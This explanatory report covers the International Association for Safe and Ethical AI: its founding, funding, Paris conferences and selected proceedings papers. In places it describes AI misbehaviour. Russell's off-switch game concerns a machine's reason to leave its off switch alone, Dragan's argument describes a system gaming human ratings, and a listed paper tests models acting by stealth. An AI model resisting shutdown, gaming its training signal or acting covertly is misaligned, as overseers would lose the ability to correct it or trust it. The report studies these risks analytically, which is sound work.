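# The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) and its agenda

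## How the association was founded, who runs it and who funds it

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit membership body founded in 2024. Its members come from research, policy and civil society, and organisations can join as affiliates. It wants developers to build AI systems that they can show to be safe, and governments to set enforceable rules instead of letting the industry regulate itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, heads the association. It holds a yearly conference, the first of which took place in Paris in February 2025.

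The Future of Life Institute, the association's main known funder, describes its mission in a 2025 grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, as ensuring that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Purdue University, which lists the association as a partner on its page *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, gives the weaker aim of ensuring that systems operate safely and ethically, without the word "guaranteed".

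The stronger wording matches the aim of Russell's own research, which Russell calls provably beneficial AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk Russell gave at Oxford, explains the idea with a game between a person and a machine that the person can switch off. The machine does not know exactly what the person wants. It is considering an action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and shutting itself down has a value of 0. If the machine instead proposes the action and leaves the person free to switch it off, the person will do so if the action would be harmful, and the expected value rises to 6. A machine that serves the person therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone while it is unsure of the person's wishes, but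 loses that reason once it is certain of them.

Russell argued that results of this kind might someday support guarantees about real systems. He was right to be cautious, because the arithmetic assumes a person who always judges correctly and a way of designing machines that differs from how today's large language models are trained.

### Two fields in one name

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. They might ask whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or resist an attempt to shut it down. AI ethics researchers work on fairness, rights, accountability and the social effects of AI systems. They might ask whether a hiring program marks women down, and who is responsible if it does.

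These questions overlap, but the people asking them have often had different training, conferences and funders. Much safety work began among people worried about machines more capable than humans, and philanthropists who shared that worry funded a good part of it. Ethics work drew more on law, social science and studies of bias in systems already in use. Some ethics researchers came to think that talk of extinction drew attention away from people harmed by existing systems and flattered companies by exaggerating what their products could do. Safety researchers answered that rules for present systems would matter little if nobody could control later ones.

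The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their strongest systems for six months. Russell signed it. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and three other critics of large language models replied that the letter's imagined futures were a distraction from present harm. Mitchell now sits on one of the association's committees, and the institute provides much of the association's funding.

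An organization that wants new laws has practical reasons to bring the two camps together. Both want disclosure, outside testing and someone to be liable when a system does damage. Legislators also have an easy excuse to do nothing when one group of experts contradicts another.

Russell, the association's president, comes from the safety side. In *Stuart Russell*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, he describes the problem as one of "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves". But in March 2026 he signed a statement that The Elders, a group of former world leaders, issued with AI researchers and others. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) lists biological, chemical and nuclear risks alongside mass surveillance, discrimination and the water that data centres draw in drought-affected regions. It calls for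 a broader meaning of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects. Russell's signature does not make the statement association policy, but it shows how far he will go towards the ethics side's concerns. A drawback of this breadth is that members who agree about disclosure may still disagree about whether human extinction belongs on a legislator's agenda.

### From Bletchley Park to incorporation

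Accounts of the association's founding usually start with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments including those of the United States and China agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian network that has since become an affiliate of the association, momentum towards cooperation then stalled, and in May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell convened to create a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI.

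"Stalled" is a harsh description of May 2024, when governments met again in Seoul and sixteen companies signed safety commitments there. But those commitments were voluntary, which is most of what the association objects to.

The Org's staff-directory entry, *Mark Nitzberg*, dates his start as interim executive director to October 2024. The association incorporated as a nonprofit in November. Three months later it opened its first conference at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) records that the conference closed with a ten-point call to action, just before governments met in the same city for the AI Action Summit.

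### Who runs it

Russell's exact title varies by source. He was president pro tempore (temporary president) in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a machine-written summary of the association's first question-and-answer webinar. Two months later The Elders listed him as president. His post may have changed, or The Elders may have shortened his title.

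Nitzberg was still interim executive director at the time of the webinar, fifteen months after he started. He has also run the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, since February 2017. *Mark Nitzberg*, his profile on the website of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, mentions earlier work at Bell Laboratories, Microsoft and Amazon. Julia Irwin is interim associate executive director, Loy Sheflott is general manager, and Amir Banifatemi sits on the board. The president and the executive director therefore come from the same university centre, and both held provisional titles at the start of 2026. This is unremarkable for a body in its second year, but it means the association had yet to show that it could run without its founders.

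The board carries legal responsibility for the nonprofit, as in any American charity. The steering committee was the founding group, with the job of setting the association up. Policy now belongs to the Council, which develops the association's positions and gives strategic guidance on four areas of work:

- **Community:** enlarging the membership and getting members to take part.
- **Research:** building technical foundations for safety, above all mathematical methods that could support guarantees about how a system will behave.
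- **Policy:** pressing for rules, with a 2026 list that runs from children's safety to autonomous weapons.
- **Education:** improving public understanding of AI's risks.

Committees of Council members oversee particular areas, and working groups address narrower questions. The Council narrowed about fifty proposals to a set of goals for 2026, according to Stellar Moments. The association was also setting up regional chapters and seeking liaison status with ISO, the international standards body, and accreditation at the United Nations and UNESCO.

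CDAC Network's director was appointed to the Council, which suggests that the first Council, at least, was not elected. This matters because a membership body usually gets its authority from a vote of its members.

### What an affiliate does

CDAC Network, which works on communication with people caught up in crises, is a good example of an affiliate from outside the AI world. In its announcement, it describes affiliation as a connection to a worldwide community of researchers, policymakers and civil-society groups with the same goal. It mentions no fee, vote or binding duty. ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with technology and conflict, says it became an affiliate by invitation. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, another affiliate, similarly describes the arrangement as a shared commitment to research and dialogue.

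On this evidence, affiliation alone is a weak tie. CDAC Network's influence comes mainly through its executive director, Helen McElhinney, who sits on the Council and its Community Committee. She also chairs a working group on transparency, which CDAC Network links to people's "right to know" when an AI system has played a part in a decision affecting them. The same right underpins the SAFE AI Framework, a forthcoming project of which she is a founding architect. An affiliate's director has therefore brought a concern from humanitarian work into the association and now leads the group that will develop it. If the working group produces a policy that the Council adopts, an affiliate will have shaped the association's agenda. If not, the affiliation will have had little practical effect.

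### How many have joined

An undated CDAC Network announcement, online by June 2026, puts individual membership at more than 2,000. The number of affiliates is less certain, and the only two counts are both machine-written. Stellar Moments gives 136 organisations from over 100 countries as of 29 January 2026. Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)*, which is undated, gives over 120 affiliates in dozens of countries and several thousand members.

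The two affiliate figures are roughly consistent, and 120 to 140 is a reasonable estimate for early 2026. The "over 100 countries" is harder to believe, because it would mean that nearly every affiliate came from a different country. It more likely describes the individual members, or is a mistake in the summary. For comparison, the second annual conference, at UNESCO House in Paris, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

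Two thousand members is a respectable start for a young professional body, but the figure gives little indication of how many are active. The Council made participation a goal for 2026, which suggests that Council members saw room for more.

### Money and independence

The Future of Life Institute has announced two grants to the association, worth $3.8 million in total. The first, of $1.85 million, is dated 1 February 2025, days before the Paris conference. The second, of $1.95 million, appears in the institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), dated 17 July 2026. Both are for general support, so the association can decide how to spend them.

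Impala, a service that compiles data on American charities, lists two grants to the association in 2024, from the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research on threats to human survival. The median grant was $875,000, which for two grants is also the average, so they totalled about $1.75 million. The larger exceeded $1.5 million, which leaves at most $250,000 for the smaller. The larger grant may well be part of the $1.85 million that the Future of Life Institute announced a few months later, so adding the figures together could count the same money twice.

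No public accounts are available for the association. Impala has no Form 990 for it, the annual return in which an American charity discloses its income, spending and officers' pay. This may be an ordinary delay, since a new charity's first return can take well over a year to appear. Without one, outsiders cannot work out what share of the budget comes from any one funder. Impala lists the association as tax-exempt and eligible for tax-deductible gifts. It also gives the headquarters as San Diego, though public descriptions usually say Paris.

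This matters because the association presents itself as independent of the AI industry. Stellar Moments reports that the association accepts no corporate gifts and runs only on volunteers. The first claim is plausible, and no known grant contradicts it. The second is hard to reconcile with receiving nearly $2 million of general support at a time and listing a general manager among its officers. It may refer to the Council and committees, whose members commonly serve unpaid in bodies of this kind. Both claims come from a machine-generated summary of a webinar, so neither is very reliable.

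The association is arguably independent in the ways that matter most. It lobbies for rules on AI companies, so taking money from those companies would do the most damage to its independence. The Future of Life Institute sells no AI models and did not tie its grants to particular projects. The Council also does not seem to be filled with the institute's allies. It includes Mitchell, and the subject of McElhinney's working group belongs at least as much to the ethics tradition as to the institute's longstanding worries about superhuman machines.

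However, the institute has a stake in the debate the association wants to influence. It followed the 2023 letter with a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its co-founder, Max Tegmark, took part in the association's first conference, and its website lists Russell among researchers who care about existential safety. None of this is improper, but the institute could influence the association without attaching conditions to its grants, because it can decline to renew them. The second grant came less than eighteen months after the first.

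Companies also have access to the association through their employees. The steering committee has included staff of Microsoft and IBM. Of the six members of the Community Committee whom CDAC Network names, three work for companies: Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni at Hugging Face, and Francesca Rossi at IBM. Because the association depends on volunteers, committee work done on a company's payroll is close to a corporate donation. In defence of this arrangement, a body writing rules for AI needs people who know how companies build it, and Mitchell in particular has spent years criticising the industry's habits. That is a fair defence of the individuals, but the association would answer the concern better by publishing a rule on conflicts of interest.

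Based on public information, the association appears to depend heavily on funding from the Future of Life Institute and not on money from AI companies. The grants alone are not enough to determine whether this dependence affects its positions. There would be less reason for concern if the association had a second funder of similar size or took a formal position that the institute openly disliked.

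## The February 2025 Paris conference and its ten-point call to action

The association held its first conference, IASEAI '25, on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's La Muette headquarters in Paris. Admission was free but by invitation only. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, applicants had to send a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. Everyone else could watch a livestream, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025).

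CDAC Network, which took part, says thousands of people attended. No published count separates in-person from online attendees, but most were probably online, since even the second conference drew only hundreds.

The programme had more than 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto research centre whose advisers and affiliates spoke at the event. Three Nobel laureates gave keynotes: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who appeared remotely, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. ICT4Peace lists parallel tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and the control of real systems. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's blog post, mentions a poster on DarkBench, which tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour such as flattery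 and tricks to keep people talking, and another on what Islamic ethics implies for machines that care for the sick and elderly.

### From loss of control to fair lending

According to *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, a report by the market research firm Forrester, Russell opened with a warning that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but was pursuing a third option. He compared the situation to the entire human race boarding an aeroplane that must stay aloft forever, with no safety standards. Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes, but Russell's aeroplane cannot be allowed to crash even once. His comparison therefore supports demanding evidence of safety in advance, though it persuades only people who already accept that an AI failure could be irreversible.

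Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, addressed that doubt, telling the conference that "there is a clear technical path to misalignment". Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its designers did not intend. The best-known illustration, which many people dismiss as science fiction, is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. The usual argument is that designers cannot write down everything people care about, so they train a system on a stand-in, such as human ratings of its answers. A capable system may then learn to earn high ratings in ways the raters would reject if they understood them. Misalignment could therefore come out of ordinary engineering, but the argument does not establish how likely it is or how bad it would be.

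Evi Micha gave a mathematical talk about the same stand-in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies commonly use to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a score to each answer. The standard Bradley-Terry-Luce model assumes that if answers *a* and *b* have scores *r(a)* and *r(b)*, a person prefers *a* with probability

e^*r(a)* / (e^*r(a)* + e^*r(b)*).

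Fitting one set of scores to people's preferences is reasonable if everyone shares the same values and people differ only by chance. When they really disagree, it amounts to holding an election, and theorists can judge it as they would any voting rule. One basic test is unanimity, which requires *a* to score higher than *b* if everybody prefers *a*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Micha showed the standard model fails basic principles of this sort. She proposed new rules, called "linear social choice", in which a person's preferences and the learned score are both weighted sums of an answer's features.

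*What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Alistair Knott, reports Stiglitz's argument that AI's main problems are sociopolitical, because companies' interests do not match society's. His example was American healthcare, and he called trillion-dollar companies "testimony to regulatory failure". He expected one company to dominate if AI advances quickly. He wanted rules, taxes and intellectual property law that would protect reliable information as a public good, but he was pessimistic even with such measures. SCTY quotes him as saying that regulation can help align AI with the good of society but "will always be imperfect".

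That point is awkward for a conference whose organisers want AI systems "guaranteed" to be safe. Russell and Stiglitz were partly using the word "alignment" for different problems. Russell's off-switch game involves one person and one machine, so a guarantee about that pair would not settle whose wishes the machine should serve when a company owns it. A company with perfectly public-spirited owners could still build an AI system it could not control. An agenda that addresses both problems needs both engineering and competition law, because success in one would not make up for failure in the other.

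Derek Leben, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, spoke about bias, a problem some participants had given up hope of solving. Bias is hard to address because reasonable measures of fairness conflict. A lender can approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or make the same proportion of mistakes about each, but if the groups repay at different rates, it cannot do both unless its predictions are worthless. Leben drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Leben proposed combining several fairness measures and ranking them by priority, so that a designer knows which to give up first. Forrester found this one of the more compelling proposals. Participants still disagreed about how to measure bias, though most agreed that developers should involve the affected people early.

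Margaret Mitchell and Max Tegmark, who had taken opposite sides in the 2023 dispute over a pause in AI development, both argued at the conference for limits on AI autonomy. Mitchell said that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed". Tegmark opposed building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most kinds of work, and favoured "tool AI" for specific jobs. He wanted regulators to inspect models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and said that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters faced more safety standards than AI did. Mitchell worries about the harm people suffer as they hand over control to software, while Tegmark worries about humanity losing control altogether. Their agreement despite these different concerns suggests that the association's two camps can support at least some of the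 same policies.

### What the association asked for

Russell closed the conference with the call to action. It matters more than any of the talks because it states the association's own position rather than an individual speaker's. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the association drew it from the research and discussions at the conference and addressed it to lawmakers, academics and the public. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that sent a representative, describes the audience as policymakers, researchers and industry leaders.

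Published summaries identify five of the ten points. Most of them are too general to check.

The broadest request in the call to action is to recognise the significance of new developments in AI. It applies to everyone in the audience but requires no specific action. In an accompanying comment, Russell said that highly capable AI is "likely to be the biggest event in human history".

The association also called for preventing institutional and social disruption caused by AI. This is mainly a job for lawmakers, and it reflects the worries of Stiglitz and of Ressa, who argued that online information systems reward lying and help to elect autocrats. But there is no agreed measure of such disruption, and a government could claim success whenever the worst had not yet happened. The request is also impossible to meet if taken literally, since any technology that changes how people work will disrupt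 something.

The request for more publicly funded research is the easiest to check, because governments publish budgets. However, the institute's summary includes no amount, deadline or definition of what research would count, so a ministry that moved money into AI for manufacturing could say it had complied.

Of the ten points, binding safety standards would require the most of governments. Observers can check whether a country has such a law and penalties for breaking it, but the law's effect depends largely on which systems it covers and how safe they must be. The same week, Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025) also called on the summit to pursue enforceable rules, on human rights grounds, along with a right to an explanation of decisions made with AI.

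The remaining request that summaries identify is for global cooperation. Almost any international meeting could count towards it.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, partly defended this generality at the conference. "We don't currently know what limits and requirements and standards" to impose, she said, and governments should meanwhile build the capacity to respond. This is a good reason to leave out technical thresholds, but it does not explain the lack of dates, sums of money or named institutions. Some speakers were more specific than the association. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental effects, wanted regulators to make companies account fully for their energy sources, emissions and product lifecycles, and an auditor could check those accounts.

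### What governments signed four days later

The call came out on a Friday, and the AI Action Summit opened the following Monday. France and India chaired the summit, and Knott counts 58 countries that signed its closing Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. No source shows that the call changed the statement's wording. The same concerns were circulating all over Paris that week, which better explains any resemblance between the two.

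The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) somewhat resembles the association's call to action. Its signatories call the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift", which arguably met the association's request for recognition within days. They also committed to international cooperation, to studying AI's effects on jobs and energy use, and to avoiding concentrated markets. Stiglitz and Crawford had raised several of these subjects at the OECD.

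The safety side did much worse, as the signatories set no mandatory tests, thresholds or deadline for binding law. Knott observes that they did not mention the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. Tegmark said that the summit should at least have addressed the concerns in that review, according to an article in the Taipei Times (2025). The article also calls for requiring companies to test new systems before release and share the results, setting a date for international law, and defining capability levels that would trigger further audits. Tegmark also complained that the declaration "completely ignores" the Bletchley consensus on risk. That is slightly overstated, since the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, though they added no obligations.

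Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note that deliberately limits the text to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. This excludes weapons that decide on their own whom to attack and when, which The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* describes as one of Russell's greatest fears.

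The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain, at least officially, wanted more substance. Its government said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that governments should put growth first. Knott suggests that words such as "inclusive" also put the Americans off, which is plausible but only his reading. Computer Weekly reports that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal would damage Britain's reputation for leadership on trustworthy AI.

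The summit had critics on both sides of the association's membership. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from a British defence and security think tank, objects that the organisers left no place in the programme for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The digital rights group TEDIC's *AI Action Summit* describes shallow panels on human rights, many dominated by large technology firms. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, published the view that the summit had succeeded because it moved the debate from safety towards innovation and the public good. Readers who think the Bletchley summit exaggerated remote dangers will find that persuasive, but the association's members, on the whole, would not.

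### Who was missing from the OECD

The Center for AI Policy agreed with much of what its representative heard, but pointed out that the conference mostly gathered people already committed to AI safety. The summit a few days later showed that many powerful people did not share that commitment. The Center argued that advocates must engage people who worry about economic competitiveness or national security, perhaps by reserving strict rules for the riskiest uses of AI.

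The association does not appear to have published a reply. In its defence, anyone could apply, attendance was free, and speakers such as Stiglitz and Dragan hardly agreed about what the problem was. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn named the conference among events where safety discussions had seriously engaged with present-day harms. Yet the disagreement was among people who want rules. Sceptics could instead attend a large conference on AI, science and society that opened near Paris on the same day. Its organiser, Institut Polytechnique de Paris, counted more than 3,800 participants. There Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval", according to Knott. A debate between LeCun and Russell would have tested the association's case better than another keynote in its favour.

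The ordinary companies that buy AI were also "conspicuously absent", according to Forrester, although academics, governments and leading AI vendors came. Forrester argued that these customers have the most leverage over vendors because they can refuse to buy unsafe or unfair systems. Forrester sells advice to such companies, so it has an interest in stressing their importance, but its argument is sound within limits. A bank can insist on a lending model that it can explain to its regulator, but it has much less reason to pay extra to prevent harm to strangers, which was Stiglitz's point about markets. Inviting buyers would therefore have helped more with fairness and reliability than with the catastrophic risks in Russell's opening speech.

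### What governments have done since

By December 2026, governments had made the most progress on binding standards, though only in some places. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so it met part of the request before the association made it. The Act's legal duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*, a summary of a conference session, the EU official Juha Heikkilä describes a code of practice that lets regulators update the details as the technology changes. California passed a narrower law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

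No comparable international law exists. In September 2025, lawmakers, Nobel laureates and former heads of state were still calling for binding global "red lines" on the most dangerous uses of AI (Armangau, 2025, *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, Euronews). In *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, Semafor described the appeal as part of a years-long series and judged the United States and China unlikely to act on it.

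Cooperation has continued but has not become much firmer. At a session in February 2026 that Russell also addressed, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe described AI governance as fragmented and its risk-management rules as insufficiently binding, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, agreed on commitments to protect children online, including by having chatbots adapt their language to the user's age. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's scheme for AI companies to report how they manage risk. The request for cooperation has therefore been partly met, if regular meetings and limited agreements count.

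The clearest new money for research dates from the summit. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* records that Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, launched there. The foundation is funded partly by companies and philanthropists, and its purpose is much broader than safety. This is at best partial progress towards more publicly funded research, and planning for the foundation must have begun well before the association's call.

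Preventing disruption shows the least sign of progress. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, have since signed a statement that policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to prepare for the economic effects of far more powerful AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Hundreds of AI Experts Urge Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Economic Disruption*. The signatories think such systems may arrive within ten years, and they were asking governments to begin preparations that the association had wanted under way in February 2025.

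## The 2026 conference at UNESCO and its published research

The association held its second conference, IASEAI '26, at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. It lasted a day longer than the first. Forbes reported more than 800 participants. That figure probably came from the organisers, since the article is openly admiring and calls the meeting "the most honest three days in AI this year".

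The first conference led into a summit, but this one took place the week after governments had met in New Delhi. It had no comparable political audience and relied more on workshops and research papers.

Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*, describes the plan for a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?". Gillian Hadfield, who had also spoken in 2025, proposed it with Bri Treece of Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance. The workshop was to cover "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what outcomes AI companies must achieve and independent private bodies check that they do. In the afternoon, participants were to negotiate an imaginary partnership of this kind for a field such as healthcare or finance. They would write rules on transparency and conflicts of interest, then test how well the rules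 worked when a system failed.

Regulatory markets are one way to build the capacity that Hadfield urged on governments in 2025. But if companies choose and pay their own inspectors, the inspectors have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. BABL AI, which published Werner's article and sent a speaker, sells AI audits and would gain from such a system.

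Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* lists the speakers on a panel about AI, human values and social norms. Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights. Zuzanna Wojciak of WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document abuses, spoke about how AI-generated video affects trust in real footage. Two researchers from Zurich discussed political bias in language models. Tushita Jha argued that AI research should aim to amplify human abilities rather than build intelligent agents, a position close to one Mitchell and Tegmark shared a year earlier.

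The German research centre DFKI helped to run a workshop on collaboration between disciplines, according to its *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI*. *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*, from the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre, reports that the meeting stressed an urgent need for international "red lines".

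### Were American officials there?

The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, a machine-written news summary, reports that the United States sent no "meaningful delegation". No other source confirms this. The summary repeats the attendance figures in Forbes, so the two may share a source.

The claim is plausible. The American government refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, and in July of that year it announced that it would leave UNESCO, the conference's host. But the word "meaningful" leaves unclear whether the government sent nobody or a few junior officials. This was also a meeting of researchers and campaigners, and governments had no duty to send anyone. Americans did take part, including Hadfield and Walker, so the claim can only be about officials.

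### From talks to published papers

The largest change from 2025 was the association's new research publication. Authors submitted papers for peer review, and IASEAI's template suggests that reviewers did not see their names. During review, authors could post a preprint under their own names, provided they did not say which conference they had sent it to.

AAAI Press published the accepted papers. It is the publishing arm of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a long-established scientific society. The press allowed each paper ten pages of content plus references, did not publish appendices, and registered a permanent identifier for each paper. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference appeared on 15 July 2026, and its website lists 58 items.

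Publishing the papers gives researchers a practical reason to attend, since universities reward publications far more than talks. It also lets outsiders check the work. The conference's selectivity is harder to judge because neither the association nor the publisher appears to have released the number of submissions.

The papers are listed alphabetically by first author. Surnames have little to do with subject, so the 25 from Li to Scher are a reasonable sample. Judging by titles alone, about nine are on safety, including tests of whether advanced models can act by stealth and a study of how fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken a model's safeguards. About eight are on ethics, including privacy, biased content and AI companies' environmental claims. The rest draw on both fields or fit neither neatly, including a review of 775 data centres outside the United States and a model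 that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario.

Reviewers thought the papers in the proceedings worth publishing, but publication does not make a paper's proposals association policy. The Council is responsible for that policy.

The association does not appear to have announced a date or place for a 2027 conference. The publisher numbered the proceedings volume 2 to match the conference, which suggests it expects more.

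### Are safety and ethics researchers working together?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a paper in the proceedings, examines how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. The association was founded partly to close the gap between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", then had a language model discard papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms and counted as pure safety, while 2,959 matched only ethics terms and counted as pure ethics. Only 609 (9.5%) were mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking coauthors.

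The paper's main result is that 83.1% of the links join people in the same camp. Based on the percentages reported for each camp, about 47% of links join two safety researchers, 36% join two ethics researchers, and 17% join one of each. If the same people had paired off at random, about half the links would have joined the two camps.

The calculation behind the 83.1% must have counted some authors with mixed records as safety or ethics authors, although the paper describes the figure as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". By the paper's definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two could never have written a paper together. Authors with mixed records make up 51% of the network, a sign that many people work on both subjects.

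The method is also circular, because Roytburg and Miller classify authors by the same papers that link them. Two people who write a paper together on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) both gain a safety score from it, so working together makes them look alike. To check that the result was not due to chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors at random. Shuffling removes the circular effect from the shuffled network but not from the real one, so the divide looks larger than it is.

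The paper's other measures show a much smaller gap. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two camps, which the paper treats as evidence of a fragile connection. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this fragility comes from the way co-authorship works in general. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other through co-authors, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. Ethics researchers are thus slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp and within-camp pairs is no longer statistically significant.

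The study gives good evidence that few papers use the vocabulary of both fields, and weaker evidence that researchers in the two fields don't know each other. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaking and treat groups fairly at the same time. They praise the association for bringing the fields together but point out that its call for papers tended to put them in separate tracks.

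The table of contents supports that criticism. Most titles would have suited an existing safety or ethics conference. Some papers combine the two fields, such as one by May Lynn Reese and colleagues on clinician-validated safety evaluations of how models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. So far, though, the conference mostly presents the fields side by side. That has some value, because a researcher presenting work on bias may hear a talk on stealth, but it falls short of the joint research that Roytburg and Miller want.

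### Learning inside a safety filter

The association wants developers to prove that their systems are safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers such a proof for a narrow class of systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A safety filter is a second program that checks each action the learner proposes and replaces any that would lead to disaster. Many engineers believe that these filters slow learning and leave the learner worse at its task. Oh and colleagues asked whether filters necessarily have these effects.

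The paper starts with a set of failures that must never happen, such as hitting a wall. Many methods only keep the expected amount of failure within a limit, but here the probability of failure must be exactly zero. The paper then defines the safe set as every situation from which the machine can avoid failure forever. A car travelling too fast to brake in time is outside the safe set even before it hits the wall. A perfect filter replaces every action that could take the machine out of the safe set and leaves all other actions unchanged.

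With a perfect filter, they prove, the machine never fails even while learning, and any learning algorithm that normally settles on a solution still does so. The most original part of the theorem concerns performance. If the learner gets within a small amount ε of the best possible score in the filtered world, then

*score of the filtered machine* ≥ *best score of any safe machine* − ε.

The filter never blocks a safe action, so the learner can still find any safe way of behaving. The filter also makes all behaviour safe, so nothing the learner does through it can beat the best safe behaviour. The best scores with and without the filter are therefore equal. The full proof is in an appendix, and readers of the proceedings need the preprint to check it.

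The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks: reaching a goal among four pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. Oh and colleagues repeated each run five times with different random starting points. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a situation was safe, which reduced crashes but did not eliminate them. The other filter simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then tried to stop, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely. With that filter, the car had no crashes and scored at least as well as cars trained by two standard methods. The car also learned the circle task faster, probably because it wasted less time on driving that would have ended at the wall.

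The main weakness is the assumption of a perfect filter. Engineers can calculate one exactly only for systems with up to about six continuous variables, and the simulated car's observations have more than 40. The stopping filter is safe, but nobody has shown that it never blocks a safe action, so the performance guarantee does not strictly cover it. This filter also needs an accurate simulator and a state that is known to be safe, such as a stopped car. An aircraft in flight or a power grid cannot simply stop.

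Failure is even harder to define for chatbots, because an engineer can write an equation for touching a wall but not for giving dangerous advice. Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fernández Fisac, who co-wrote the paper, have another in the proceedings, with Ravi Pandya and others, that applies control theory to guardrails for generative AI. But until someone can define the failures to avoid, a theorem like this one will help makers of robots more than makers of language models.

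### Whom Americans trust with powerful AI

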